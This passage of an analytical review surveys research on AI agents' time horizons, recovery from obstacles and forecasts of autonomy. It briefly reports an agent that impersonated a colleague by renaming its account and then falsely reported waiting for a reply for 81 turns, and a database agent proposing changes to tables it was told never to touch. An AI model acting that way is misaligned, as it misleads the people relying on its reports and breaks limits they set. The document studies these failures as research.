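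### Real codebases and missing context

In an early test, Kwa and colleagues had agents attempt a small set of changes that METR's staff had already made to internal code, which the models could not have seen in training. The agents did about as well as predicted from outside contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the times of maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

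This gap is much wider than the usual spread between baseliners, which corresponds to the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated. Using maintainers' times instead of contractors' would divide horizons by 5 to 18, so a 40-hour horizon would become roughly two to eight hours.

The choice of people whose task times are used can also affect how fast horizons seem to grow. SWE-bench Verified uses estimated times for an engineer who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be especially far below a contractor's time on the easier problems. Weaker models solve mainly those problems, so their horizons would come out too short and progress would look faster than it was. This may be one reason horizons doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's suite.

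Missing context seems to explain most of the agents' shortfall on METR's internal code. A maintainer might know, for example, which of three similar files is still in use. The contractors lacked this kind of knowledge too, so the results are little evidence that agents are especially bad at recovering from obstacles in unfamiliar code.

Agents failed the job of adding comments to ten files in every run, which fits this explanation less well. On a logistic curve with β = 0.6, o1's 39-minute horizon implies an 86% chance of success at the maintainer's time of five minutes and a 32% chance at the contractor's time of 93 minutes. If o1 made ten of the roughly 30 runs, all ten would fail only about 2% of the time, even at 32%. Something specific to the job probably stopped the agents, perhaps a requirement that maintainers knew and the instructions left out. Such a requirement would be a hidden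 difficulty, though the agents may never have noticed it.

AI companies now have much more evidence of this type, because they give real work to their own agents. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours, while the longest published horizons on TH2 are about a working week. If OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, context could account for most of the difference, since converting contractors' time to maintainers' time turns 40 hours into two to eight.

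Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a wider gap at 80% success. He compared models' horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons projected from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If context accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, a factor of about 2 to 8 remains for everything else, including unstated standards, slow feedback and poor recovery. This is a rough estimate, because the METR horizons are projections and the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of code changes at one organisation.

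OpenAI's results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. An agent monitoring a run can face outside changes, such as a machine failing overnight, so the 79% is mildly encouraging. But many training runs may need no intervention, and a stalled one may need only a standard restart.

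### Code that passes its tests and is still unusable

METR compared two ways of grading the same work in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Algorithmic scoring runs automatic tests on the result, while in holistic scoring a person judges whether it is usable. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks took developers who knew the code about 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed the code as a maintainer would, they found none that could be merged into a project's codebase without changes.

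Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon, METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 44% on tasks as long as these, close to the observed 38%. By the usual measure, working in a real project lowered the agent's success rate only slightly. Nearly all of the drop came from changing the grader.

The code often had too few tests, lacked documentation, broke the project's formatting rules, or would have been hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a version that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original task took. The agent had done much of the work, but scoring by tests alone would have recorded a complete success.

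These faults are weak evidence about recovery because the agent met no obstacle that it could see. It wrote working code and stopped, but it had missed standards that the instructions didn't state and that the surrounding code would often have shown. A more careful agent would have looked for those standards before finishing, but that is different from changing course after a setback.

A later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only about two thirds of the original human-written solutions, all of which the projects had merged.

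Halving the number of successes can shorten a horizon by more than half. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing code. Its success rate at two hours is then 25%, which with β = 0.6 implies a 50% horizon of about 34 minutes. This estimate assumes maintainers accept a larger share of passing code on shorter tasks. If they rejected half of it at every length, the agent would succeed at most half the time, even on trivial tasks, and would have no 50% horizon.

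METR does not present the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because the agents never saw the maintainers' objections. A new human contributor whose first attempt is rejected reads the comments and submits a better version. Giving agents the same chance would test recovery well, because a rejection is an obstacle that comes up during the work, usually with an explanation of what is wrong. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person.

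### Grading agents as employees

Epoch AI has used human grading for work other than code. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that apply to staff. The models had to gather context and use tools themselves. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt in February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed all of the tasks he took from his own job.

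A score of 65% is hard to compare with a success rate. A model could reach it by doing about two thirds of the tasks perfectly and the rest badly, or by doing every task about two thirds as well as Epoch wants. In the second case, it would complete no task to the required standard. The shortfall seems widespread, since the six newer models that missed the employee standard in Hong's follow-up included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

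The results show that high benchmark scores don't guarantee work that an employer would accept, but an average score can't show why a model's work fell short. The model may have lacked context, misjudged what a good research plan looks like, or given up after a problem with a tool. Only the last is clearly a failure to recover.

### Horizons outside software

Other kinds of work produce very different horizons. For its 2025 comparison of domains, METR relied on published results from nine benchmarks. Many benchmarks have only an overall published score, which is not enough to fit both the horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own suite, the results of this shortcut differed from those of the full method by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%.

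| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models, early to mid-2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | METR used a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Possibly not meaningful | Not estimated |

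The computer-use figures come from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots, and WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR suggests poor tooling as one explanation for the short horizons, but adds that this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents did not depend on images.

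A missed click is an agent's own mistake, and it is usually easy to see because the next screenshot shows the wrong window or no change. A person would click again. If missed clicks caused most of the failures, the agents must often have failed to correct them. But an agent that misjudges a button's position once will probably misjudge it again, so it may not be able to fix a miss even when it notices one. The underlying problem seems to be poor perception, which then prevents recovery.

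METR also adjusted for human failure on OSWorld, which it does not do for its own suite. People completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divided the human times by 0.72, which raises the time assigned to every task by about 38%. Dividing by the success rate gives agents more credit for tasks that people often fail, and it would do the same for a task with a trap in it.

These results describe models from the first half of 2025. At that time, computer-use horizons were about two years behind those in the intellectual domains and growing at a similar rate. If that lag persisted, agents in late 2026 would have computer-use horizons similar to the horizons of coding agents in late 2024, when o1's was 39 minutes.

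In video understanding, length has little effect on success rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, although the longer videos were at least 15 times as long. METR thought irrelevant footage might be hiding an effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with no effect.

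METR suspects that questions about longer videos do not take more steps to answer. A question might depend on three moments in a video whether it lasts five minutes or fifty. When length does predict difficulty, METR and Ord think a longer task may contain more steps that must all succeed, whether or not those steps are routine.

The price of a job is another poor substitute for human time. The SWE-Lancer benchmark contains about 1,400 jobs from the freelancing website Upwork, which together paid more than $1 million. Price did not predict o1's success on these jobs, so METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon". It prefers the benchmark's own measure, the share of the available money that a model would have earned.

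Clients may pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers want it, so price may be a poor guide to hours. Hours may also predict success poorly on freelance work, in which case METR's method would not apply to it. We can't tell from SWE-Lancer's prices which explanation is right, or whether better-paid jobs contained more obstacles.

None of the nine benchmarks covers much of what managers or nurses do, although METR says these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

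### Length and feedback

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, agents have to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. They have a set of test cases and can run the original program when they are unsure what their version should do. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch guessed that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to do the same.

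Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. With a slope of 0.6, that implies a 16% chance of success on a task of two 40-hour weeks and about 3% on one of 17 weeks. One success would not contradict those odds, but Cotra mentions that in the same period agents also wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She thinks the results, though imperfect, were better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. She describes all of these tasks as very well specified.

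She also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. It solved four of them reliably. A missing skill can't be what stopped it in the failed runs on the roughly ten tasks that it solved only sometimes. It may have made a mistake that it didn't repair, or stuck with a failing first approach. Tasks with mixed results are therefore a better place to look for failed recovery than tasks that an agent always fails.

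METR's November 2026 update included work with much weaker feedback. Kinniment and colleagues wanted evidence about how much AI could speed up AI research, so some of their tasks depend on judgement. Newsroom America reported that on these tasks, models designed no useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though accounts differ on whether some of the evaluations were borderline. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

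Agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program but did worse than people at scoring arguments, which is a much shorter task, so task length cannot explain the results. The obvious difference is that an agent rebuilding a program can check parts of its work within seconds.

Suppose an agent gets each part of a job right 80% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every part is right. If the agent can't check its work, it has to submit its first attempt at each part, and it finishes a three-part job about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If it has a test for each part and can try up to four times, all four attempts fail only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), so it could finish a job with about 430 parts half the time. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but the test makes its horizon about 140 times longer.

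The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that fails because it has misunderstood the problem will probably fail on its fourth attempt too, and METR's repeated runs give the same result so often that this may be common. Feedback helps most with an agent's own mistakes, and it helps with a hidden difficulty only if the agent can learn something from the failed test.

MirrorCode probably involves recovery, because an agent rebuilding a program will find many cases where its output differs from the original's, and it has to work out why and change its code. But the agent doesn't have to notice unaided that something is wrong, which is the first step of recovery. The original program also doesn't change during the work, so the only obstacles are the agent's own mistakes and the original's undocumented quirks.

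MirrorCode may overstate the length of task that agents can handle. A toolkit of forty commands is partly forty small jobs, which several engineers could divide up once someone had written the shared code. Under METR's rule against tasks that split into independent pieces, the toolkit would count as less than its total of two to 17 weeks. Some of the work is probably a series of routine steps, which an agent with good tests can keep doing for a very long time.

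Fast feedback also affects what a model learns before it attempts any of these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The success on MirrorCode may therefore owe as much to years of training on checkable code as to the checks available during the task.

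People don't have a quick check when they score a philosophical argument either, and they still did better than the models. Experience seems to give them standards they can apply to an argument, or to their own draft, without a test. Models may lack those standards. If so, faster feedback during the task would help them only if it came from someone who had the standards. Epoch's results on its own staff's tasks are consistent with this, since planning a research project also depends on telling a good plan from a poor one.

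On this evidence, weak feedback limits agents more than task length does, at least in software and research. Agents have completed work that takes people weeks when they could check it, but have done worse than people on much shorter tasks without that feedback. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks also differ in subject, how precisely they state the goal, and how closely they resemble the models' training. A better experiment would give agents the same long task with and without access to the tests, and compare how many of their own mistakes they found.

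Feedback also affects how reliable an agent has to be before its work is useful. Kwa writes in a note for METR that some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, a 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than a 50% horizon, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks shorter than half an hour. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR's suites are too small to measure such high reliability. Kwa also warns that a test set without enough variety may leave out the kind of task an agent would fail in real use.

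## Tests that put obstacles in the agent's way

In the studies so far, agents met whatever obstacles their tasks happened to contain, and researchers had to infer recovery from the results. In some newer studies, researchers control the obstacle by lengthening a task step by step, or by running it with and without a planted fault, and watch what the agent does. Other researchers trace failed runs back to the first error.

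### Longer versions of the same task

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. The paper defines a task's horizon as the smallest number of actions that completes it. Buying headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, has a horizon of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes this meaning of horizon, a property of the task, from METR's, which describes what an agent can do.

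HORIZON lengthens operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as one or two permission checks. It lengthens web and robot tasks by joining separate tasks into one. Under METR's rule, the joined tasks would count as several short ones, and the inserted checks are routine, so the benchmark mostly tests chaining routine steps.

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success stayed steady or declined slowly over the first few extensions and then collapsed. The collapse came after very few extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

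A plateau followed by a collapse means that the later parts of the task are riskier than the earlier ones, which fits Zhao's estimates of a rising hazard for some of METR's models. If the error rate were constant, the largest drop would come first. For example, an agent that gets each added part right 90% of the time would succeed in 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% of runs as the task grows. Joining tasks also adds work, though, such as checking that stacking one set of blocks has not knocked over another.

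A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on 40 runs. As tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten instructions became the dominant failures. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on one of them. This is the agent's own mistake, but unlike a misplaced backslash, it produces no error message. The study covers only two model families of similar age, so it can't show whether agents with longer METR horizons last longer before failing.

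### Errors that make later errors more likely

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that the exponential growth METR finds in task horizons could occur without any recovery. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its 50% horizon is the number of steps H for which p^H = 0.5. This horizon doubles from one step to two, four, eight, 16 and 32 as p rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so small gains could sustain the growth.

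The same paper also found that accuracy does not stay constant during a run. Its experiments, as summarised in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave the models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that only the execution was left. In models that answer without first reasoning at length, earlier errors raised the rate of later ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 model stayed relatively stable up to turn 100 in its "thinking" mode.

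On tasks where one unrepaired slip means failure, this build-up affects the horizon only of agents that repair their slips, because the others fail at their first slip. Take the invented agent C, which repaired nine slips in ten. If the record of its earlier slips doubles its slip rate, its hazard also doubles, even though it still repairs nine in ten. A repaired slip can therefore make failure more likely later in the run. Models that reason at length may have gained longer horizons partly by avoiding this effect, which would be an improvement in steadiness more than in repair.

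### Where errors enter failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a job. Most of the jobs were research questions. The AI model Claude read each run in full and marked the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. If each run had one error at a random point, half would come after the midpoint. Early decisions therefore seem especially risky, although a stuck agent keeps running after its error, and the longer it runs, the earlier the error falls as a fraction of the run.

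An example from an earlier benchmark shows how long an early error can last. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

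The paper also reports that no response fully removed an error's effects. This follows almost automatically from the method, because the annotator marked only errors that led to the failure, which excludes errors the agents had repaired. In 11 runs the annotator marked a later error than the step people had labelled decisive, usually because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake. The study does not count those recoveries.

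In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in one of the two source collections, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter's intervention was an outside change, but it ended the runs in a way no agent could have dealt with, so they did not test recovery.

Snorkel AI compared successful and failed runs by eight models. Agents met 2.09 errors per task they passed and recovered from 95.0% of them, compared with 2.71 errors per task they failed and a recovery rate of 73.5%. If these rates pool all errors, failed tasks averaged about 0.72 unrepaired errors each, so at least 28% of failed tasks had none. Those failures must have come from something the study did not log as an error, such as a wrong answer that produced no error message.

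### One false assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, came closest to testing recovery with pairs of tasks. They started from tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved by typing commands into a terminal, and identified an unstated assumption each solution depended on, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They made the assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and scoring stayed the same, and the agent got no warning. They kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find a new one.

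The obstacle is in place when the run begins, so it is a hidden difficulty. Seven models attempted 345 pairs of tasks, five times each. The table gives success rates for the 140 pairs built from the Endless Terminals collection, and the share of successes that each model kept there and on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Original task | Altered task | Share kept | Share kept, Terminal-Bench 2 |
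| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 61% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 33% |

Singh and colleagues stress that strong results on the original tasks do not reliably predict adaptation, and GPT-5.4-mini is a clear example. But the models that did better on the original tasks mostly kept a larger share of their successes. The rank correlation between the two measures, where 1 means an identical order, is 0.64 on Endless Terminals, 0.86 on Terminal-Bench 2, and 0.93 on a third collection. This somewhat supports the view that general ability and recovery grow together.

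The support weakens if the altered tasks are simply harder, because extra difficulty reduces a weak agent's success rate by a larger proportion than a strong agent's. On a logistic curve with β = 0.6, the alterations to Endless Terminals lowered the average model's success rate about as much as making the tasks eight times longer would. The equivalent increase in length was slightly larger for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-OSS-120B. Singh and colleagues did not time people on either version, so we don't know how much harder the alterations made the tasks for a person.

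A language model judged how far each run got towards recovery. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something had changed about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% of runs and revised its approach in 78%, while Grok did so in only 55% and 47%. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed, as GPT-4 did in METR's 2025 transcripts. When the instructions stated what had changed, the models regained an average of 72% of the success they had lost. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what was wrong rather than acting on it.

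Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways. After ordinary practice on terminal tasks, it succeeded on 56.9% of original tasks and 11.1% of altered ones. When half of the practice tasks were altered, the rates were 56.2% and 27.6%. Success on original tasks was nearly the same, but the second version recovered two and a half times as often. This is strong evidence that results on tasks without obstacles can't be used to judge how well an agent recovers, though it comes from one small model and short tasks.

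### Visible and silent faults

Some obstacles, such as a read-only folder, produce an error message, while others, such as the online shop's prices in cents, do not. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of fault in 400 tasks that chain together simulated tools, such as a stock-price lookup and an email sender. A visible fault returned an error. A silent one returned a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each fault was either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. They tested nine models and measured how often the models recovered from the faults they met. The averages below are for runs in which the prompt warned the models that tools might fail.

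| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

An agent can fix a temporary fault just by calling the tool again, so the gap between 81% and 28% comes almost entirely from noticing. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the undisturbed tasks but only 6% of those with a silent temporary fault. The warning raised that to 28%, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7% to 43%. For permanent faults, fixing is hard too, since the agent needs another route to the goal. (Zhu and colleagues also count stopping as recovery when no route exists, so their rates are not purely rates of finishing the task.)

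They also compared six models with downloadable weights by size. A model with ten times as many parameters completed about 18 percentage points more of the undisturbed tasks, but recovered from only about 5 points more of the faults. This fits the view that models get better at routine work much faster than at recovery. But six models is a small sample, and size is a rough stand-in for time horizon, since models of the same size can have very different horizons.

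Experiments with web agents had similar results. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents passed 54% of checkpoints on undisturbed sites, 46% when some actions failed, and 26% when the sites responded differently to familiar actions. Repeated attempts did not help the agents adapt to the changed responses. Unlike failed actions, these changes made the agents' understanding of the site wrong.

### Changes during the work

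METR's suites contain almost no outside changes, so the best evidence about such changes comes from elsewhere. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) had 15 models direct a simulated robot that tidies tables and rooms. They ran 84 scenes undisturbed and then with each of six disturbances, such as an action failing or an object moving to the wrong place. The agent's own progress triggered the disturbances.

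Most of the disturbances had little effect. Moving an object or undoing a finished part of the job changed the average success rate by less than three percentage points. Hiding an object behind something else had the largest effect, lowering the average by 10.4 points on tabletop tasks and 4.4 on indoor tasks. These averages understate the effect on capable agents, because the seven open-source models almost never succeeded, so their success rates could barely fall. If the other eight models accounted for the whole tabletop drop, their success rates fell by about 20 points on average.

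The effect may be mild because the agent in the simulated world gets a new description of everything visible after each action, so it often sees a displaced object at once. In the online-shop example, the agent would get no such notice when the service switches off its old login method.

Wang and Li also scored noticing a failed action separately from choosing the right repair, and the agents were generally better at noticing. Agents that recovered took about 36 steps to do so, more than the shortest solution to a whole task, which averaged about 22 steps.

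The study's overall recovery scores add little information beyond its success scores. In both the tabletop and indoor tests, every model's recovery rate was within about three points of its success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 78.4% of tabletop runs and recovered from 78.6% of disturbances. This could mean that recovery and general ability are the same thing in this setting, or only that an agent able to finish these tasks counts as having recovered along the way.

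Agents may also adapt over several tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models on series of tasks in which they could use experience from earlier tasks, and changed the environment partway through. On the first affected task, the benefit of experience fell by about 36 points. By the fourth, the benefit had fully returned after changes to the environment's structure but was still nearly nine points lower after changes to the tools. METR runs each task from a fresh start, so its horizons do not capture this slower recovery.

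### Do agents with longer horizons recover better?

The most direct test would compare models' rankings by recovery and by METR's horizon, but few models have been measured on both. As of its May 2026 update, METR's page includes one of Singh and colleagues' seven models (GPT-OSS-120B), one of Zhu and colleagues' nine (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two of Wang and Li's 15 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). That is too few to compute a correlation. Adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the page lists as missing, would bring the largest overlap to four.

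Even within Wang and Li's study, the ranking of the two models was not stable across settings. On tabletops, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 63% of disturbances and GPT-5.4 from 25%, but indoors the rates were 43% and 44%.

An older benchmark, *Recovery-Bench*, offers suggestive evidence. It starts an agent in the middle of another agent's failed run, with the damaged files and a record of what the earlier agent did, so the obstacle is the earlier agent's mistakes. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, found that the models that did best from a fresh start did not do best on this test, and that GPT-5 rose especially far in the ranking.

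GPT-5 also had the longest published METR horizon in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 50% horizon as two hours 17 minutes, ahead of Grok 4 at one hour 50 minutes and o3 at one hour 32 minutes. METR's horizon was a better guide to recovery here than the fresh-start results on terminal tasks, as we would expect if long tasks require recovery, but one model is very little evidence.

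### The experiment that would answer the question

A better test would use the same tasks with and without one unexpected obstacle, time people on both versions, and run several agents with known time horizons many times on each version. Kwa and colleagues did something similar when they renamed the files in one task, but they also changed the question.

Suppose the original tasks take people 30 minutes and the versions with a surprise take a separate group 45 minutes. Agent D has a horizon of one hour, and agents E and F each have a horizon of ten hours. On a logistic curve with β = 0.6, D should complete 65% of the original tasks, and E and F should each complete 93%. The invented results below show what each position predicts for the versions with a surprise.

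| Agent | Original task | If horizons capture recovery | If they reflect routine chaining | If the curve cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D (1 hour) | 65% | 56% | 26% | 33% |
| E (10 hours) | 93% | 90% | 37% | 79% |
| F (10 hours) | 93% | 90% | 37% | 28% |

If horizons capture recovery, the surprise lowers success only as much as the 15 minutes it adds for people, so the curve for ordinary 45-minute tasks predicts the results. If horizons reflect the chaining of routine steps, every agent gets past the surprise at the same low rate, in 40% of the runs it would otherwise have passed. If the curve cannot distinguish recovery from routine chaining, agents E and F have the same horizon but recover at very different rates.

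Interpreting the results requires the human times. If the surprise kept people busy for four hours instead of 45 minutes, the curve would predict a 23% success rate for D. The much longer task would then explain a fall from 65% to 26%, and the fall would not show a special weakness in recovery.

Singh and colleagues' results do not match any single column. Better models mostly kept more of their successes, as they would if horizons captured recovery. But GPT-5.4-mini kept far fewer than models with similar results on the original tasks, and the two versions of Qwen3-8B differed much as E and F do in the last column. The study already provides the agent data that the experiment needs for hidden difficulties, with more than 12,000 runs on each version of its tasks. It lacks human times and, for most of its models, METR horizons.

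The results would probably differ by kind of obstacle, so the experiment would need separate versions. An agent could start from a half-finished job containing a mistake, as in *Recovery-Bench*, or meet a change during the work. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) has the right design for outside changes. It runs 99 robot tasks undisturbed, then in versions where the instructions change, skills fail or an interruption forces the robot to suspend its goal. Silent faults need the closest attention because the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study recovered from them least, and because an agent with a long horizon could fail without anyone noticing until much later.

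## What this implies for forecasts of autonomy

Forecasters use METR's trend to predict when agents will be able to do a month's or a year's work without help. Nobody has yet shown how agents with different horizons cope with the same unexpected obstacle, so every such forecast assumes something about recovery, even if the forecaster never says so. That assumption can move the predicted date by months or several years.

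### From a trend to a date

Turning an exponential trend into a forecast takes two numbers, the current horizon h₀ and the number of months D in which it doubles. The time until the horizon reaches a length H is

D × log₂(H / h₀)

Kwa and colleagues estimated D by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. They extended the line to predict that AI would reach a horizon of a month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes in early 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years, which puts the date in spring 2029.

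The trend was already steepening. OpenAI's o3 was so far above the long-run trend line that a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post from early 2026, found that time horizons doubled every three to four months among models released since 2024. In November 2026, Faisal reported, citing The Information, that METR's update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

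Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every 207 days, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven months. That would be in mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

METR trusts the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model, with good reason. If METR had overstated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that grow with task length could change the doubling time, but Kwa's January 2026 note for METR argues that they hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out, however, that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could be misjudging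 how much growth sped up in 2025.

The recent trend is more exposed to this problem because it covers a much narrower range. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours in late 2025, and the best models had about 40 hours a year later. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the human times for the 40-hour tasks were double what they should be, only two doublings would remain, and the doubling time would be almost six months. Faisal reports that the human times in METR's new suite are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler suggests, but could not test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Their times would then be too short for an ordinary professional, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

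Between 2023 and late 2024, models crossed the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which took little improvement in ability. The flat stretch may therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years, but not the growth since then, all of which took place above 30 minutes.

### A lower level or slower growth

If unexpected obstacles make agents worse at messy work, their time horizon on that work might be shorter than the published one by a constant factor but grow just as fast, or it might grow more slowly.

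If the horizon on messy work is shorter than the horizon on tidy tasks by a constant factor, every forecast is delayed by the same amount. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about 12 months for a tenfold shorter horizon and about 24 months for a hundredfold shorter one. If the horizon on messy work grows more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks, the longest that METR thought TH1.1 could measure reliably.

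| Messy work compared with tidy work | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No different | 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12 |
| Ten times shorter | 1.6 hours | 3.6 months | 24 |
| A hundred times shorter | 10 minutes | 3.6 months | 36 |
| Grows half as fast | 16 hours | 7.2 months | 24 |
| Ten times shorter and grows half as fast | 1.6 hours | 7.2 months | 48 |

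The horizon for messy work reaches one month after 24 months whether it is ten times shorter than the horizon for tidy work or grows half as fast, but the two cases differ at longer horizons. Tidy work reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, about a working year, after 25 months. Messy work reaches it after 37 months if its horizon is ten times shorter, and after 50 months if its horizon grows half as fast.

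METR's messiness study found similar growth on messier and tidier tasks up to May 2025, which favours a constant factor. Most of the evidence for slower growth is later, such as Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics.

Naam makes the strongest version of this case. He estimates that on September 1, 2026 the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks, compared with about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which are ratios of 133 and 177. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models. If the gap were constant, internal horizons would lag METR-style ones by about 18 months at the smallest of these ratios and about 27 months even at the largest, given the current rate of growth. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October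 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

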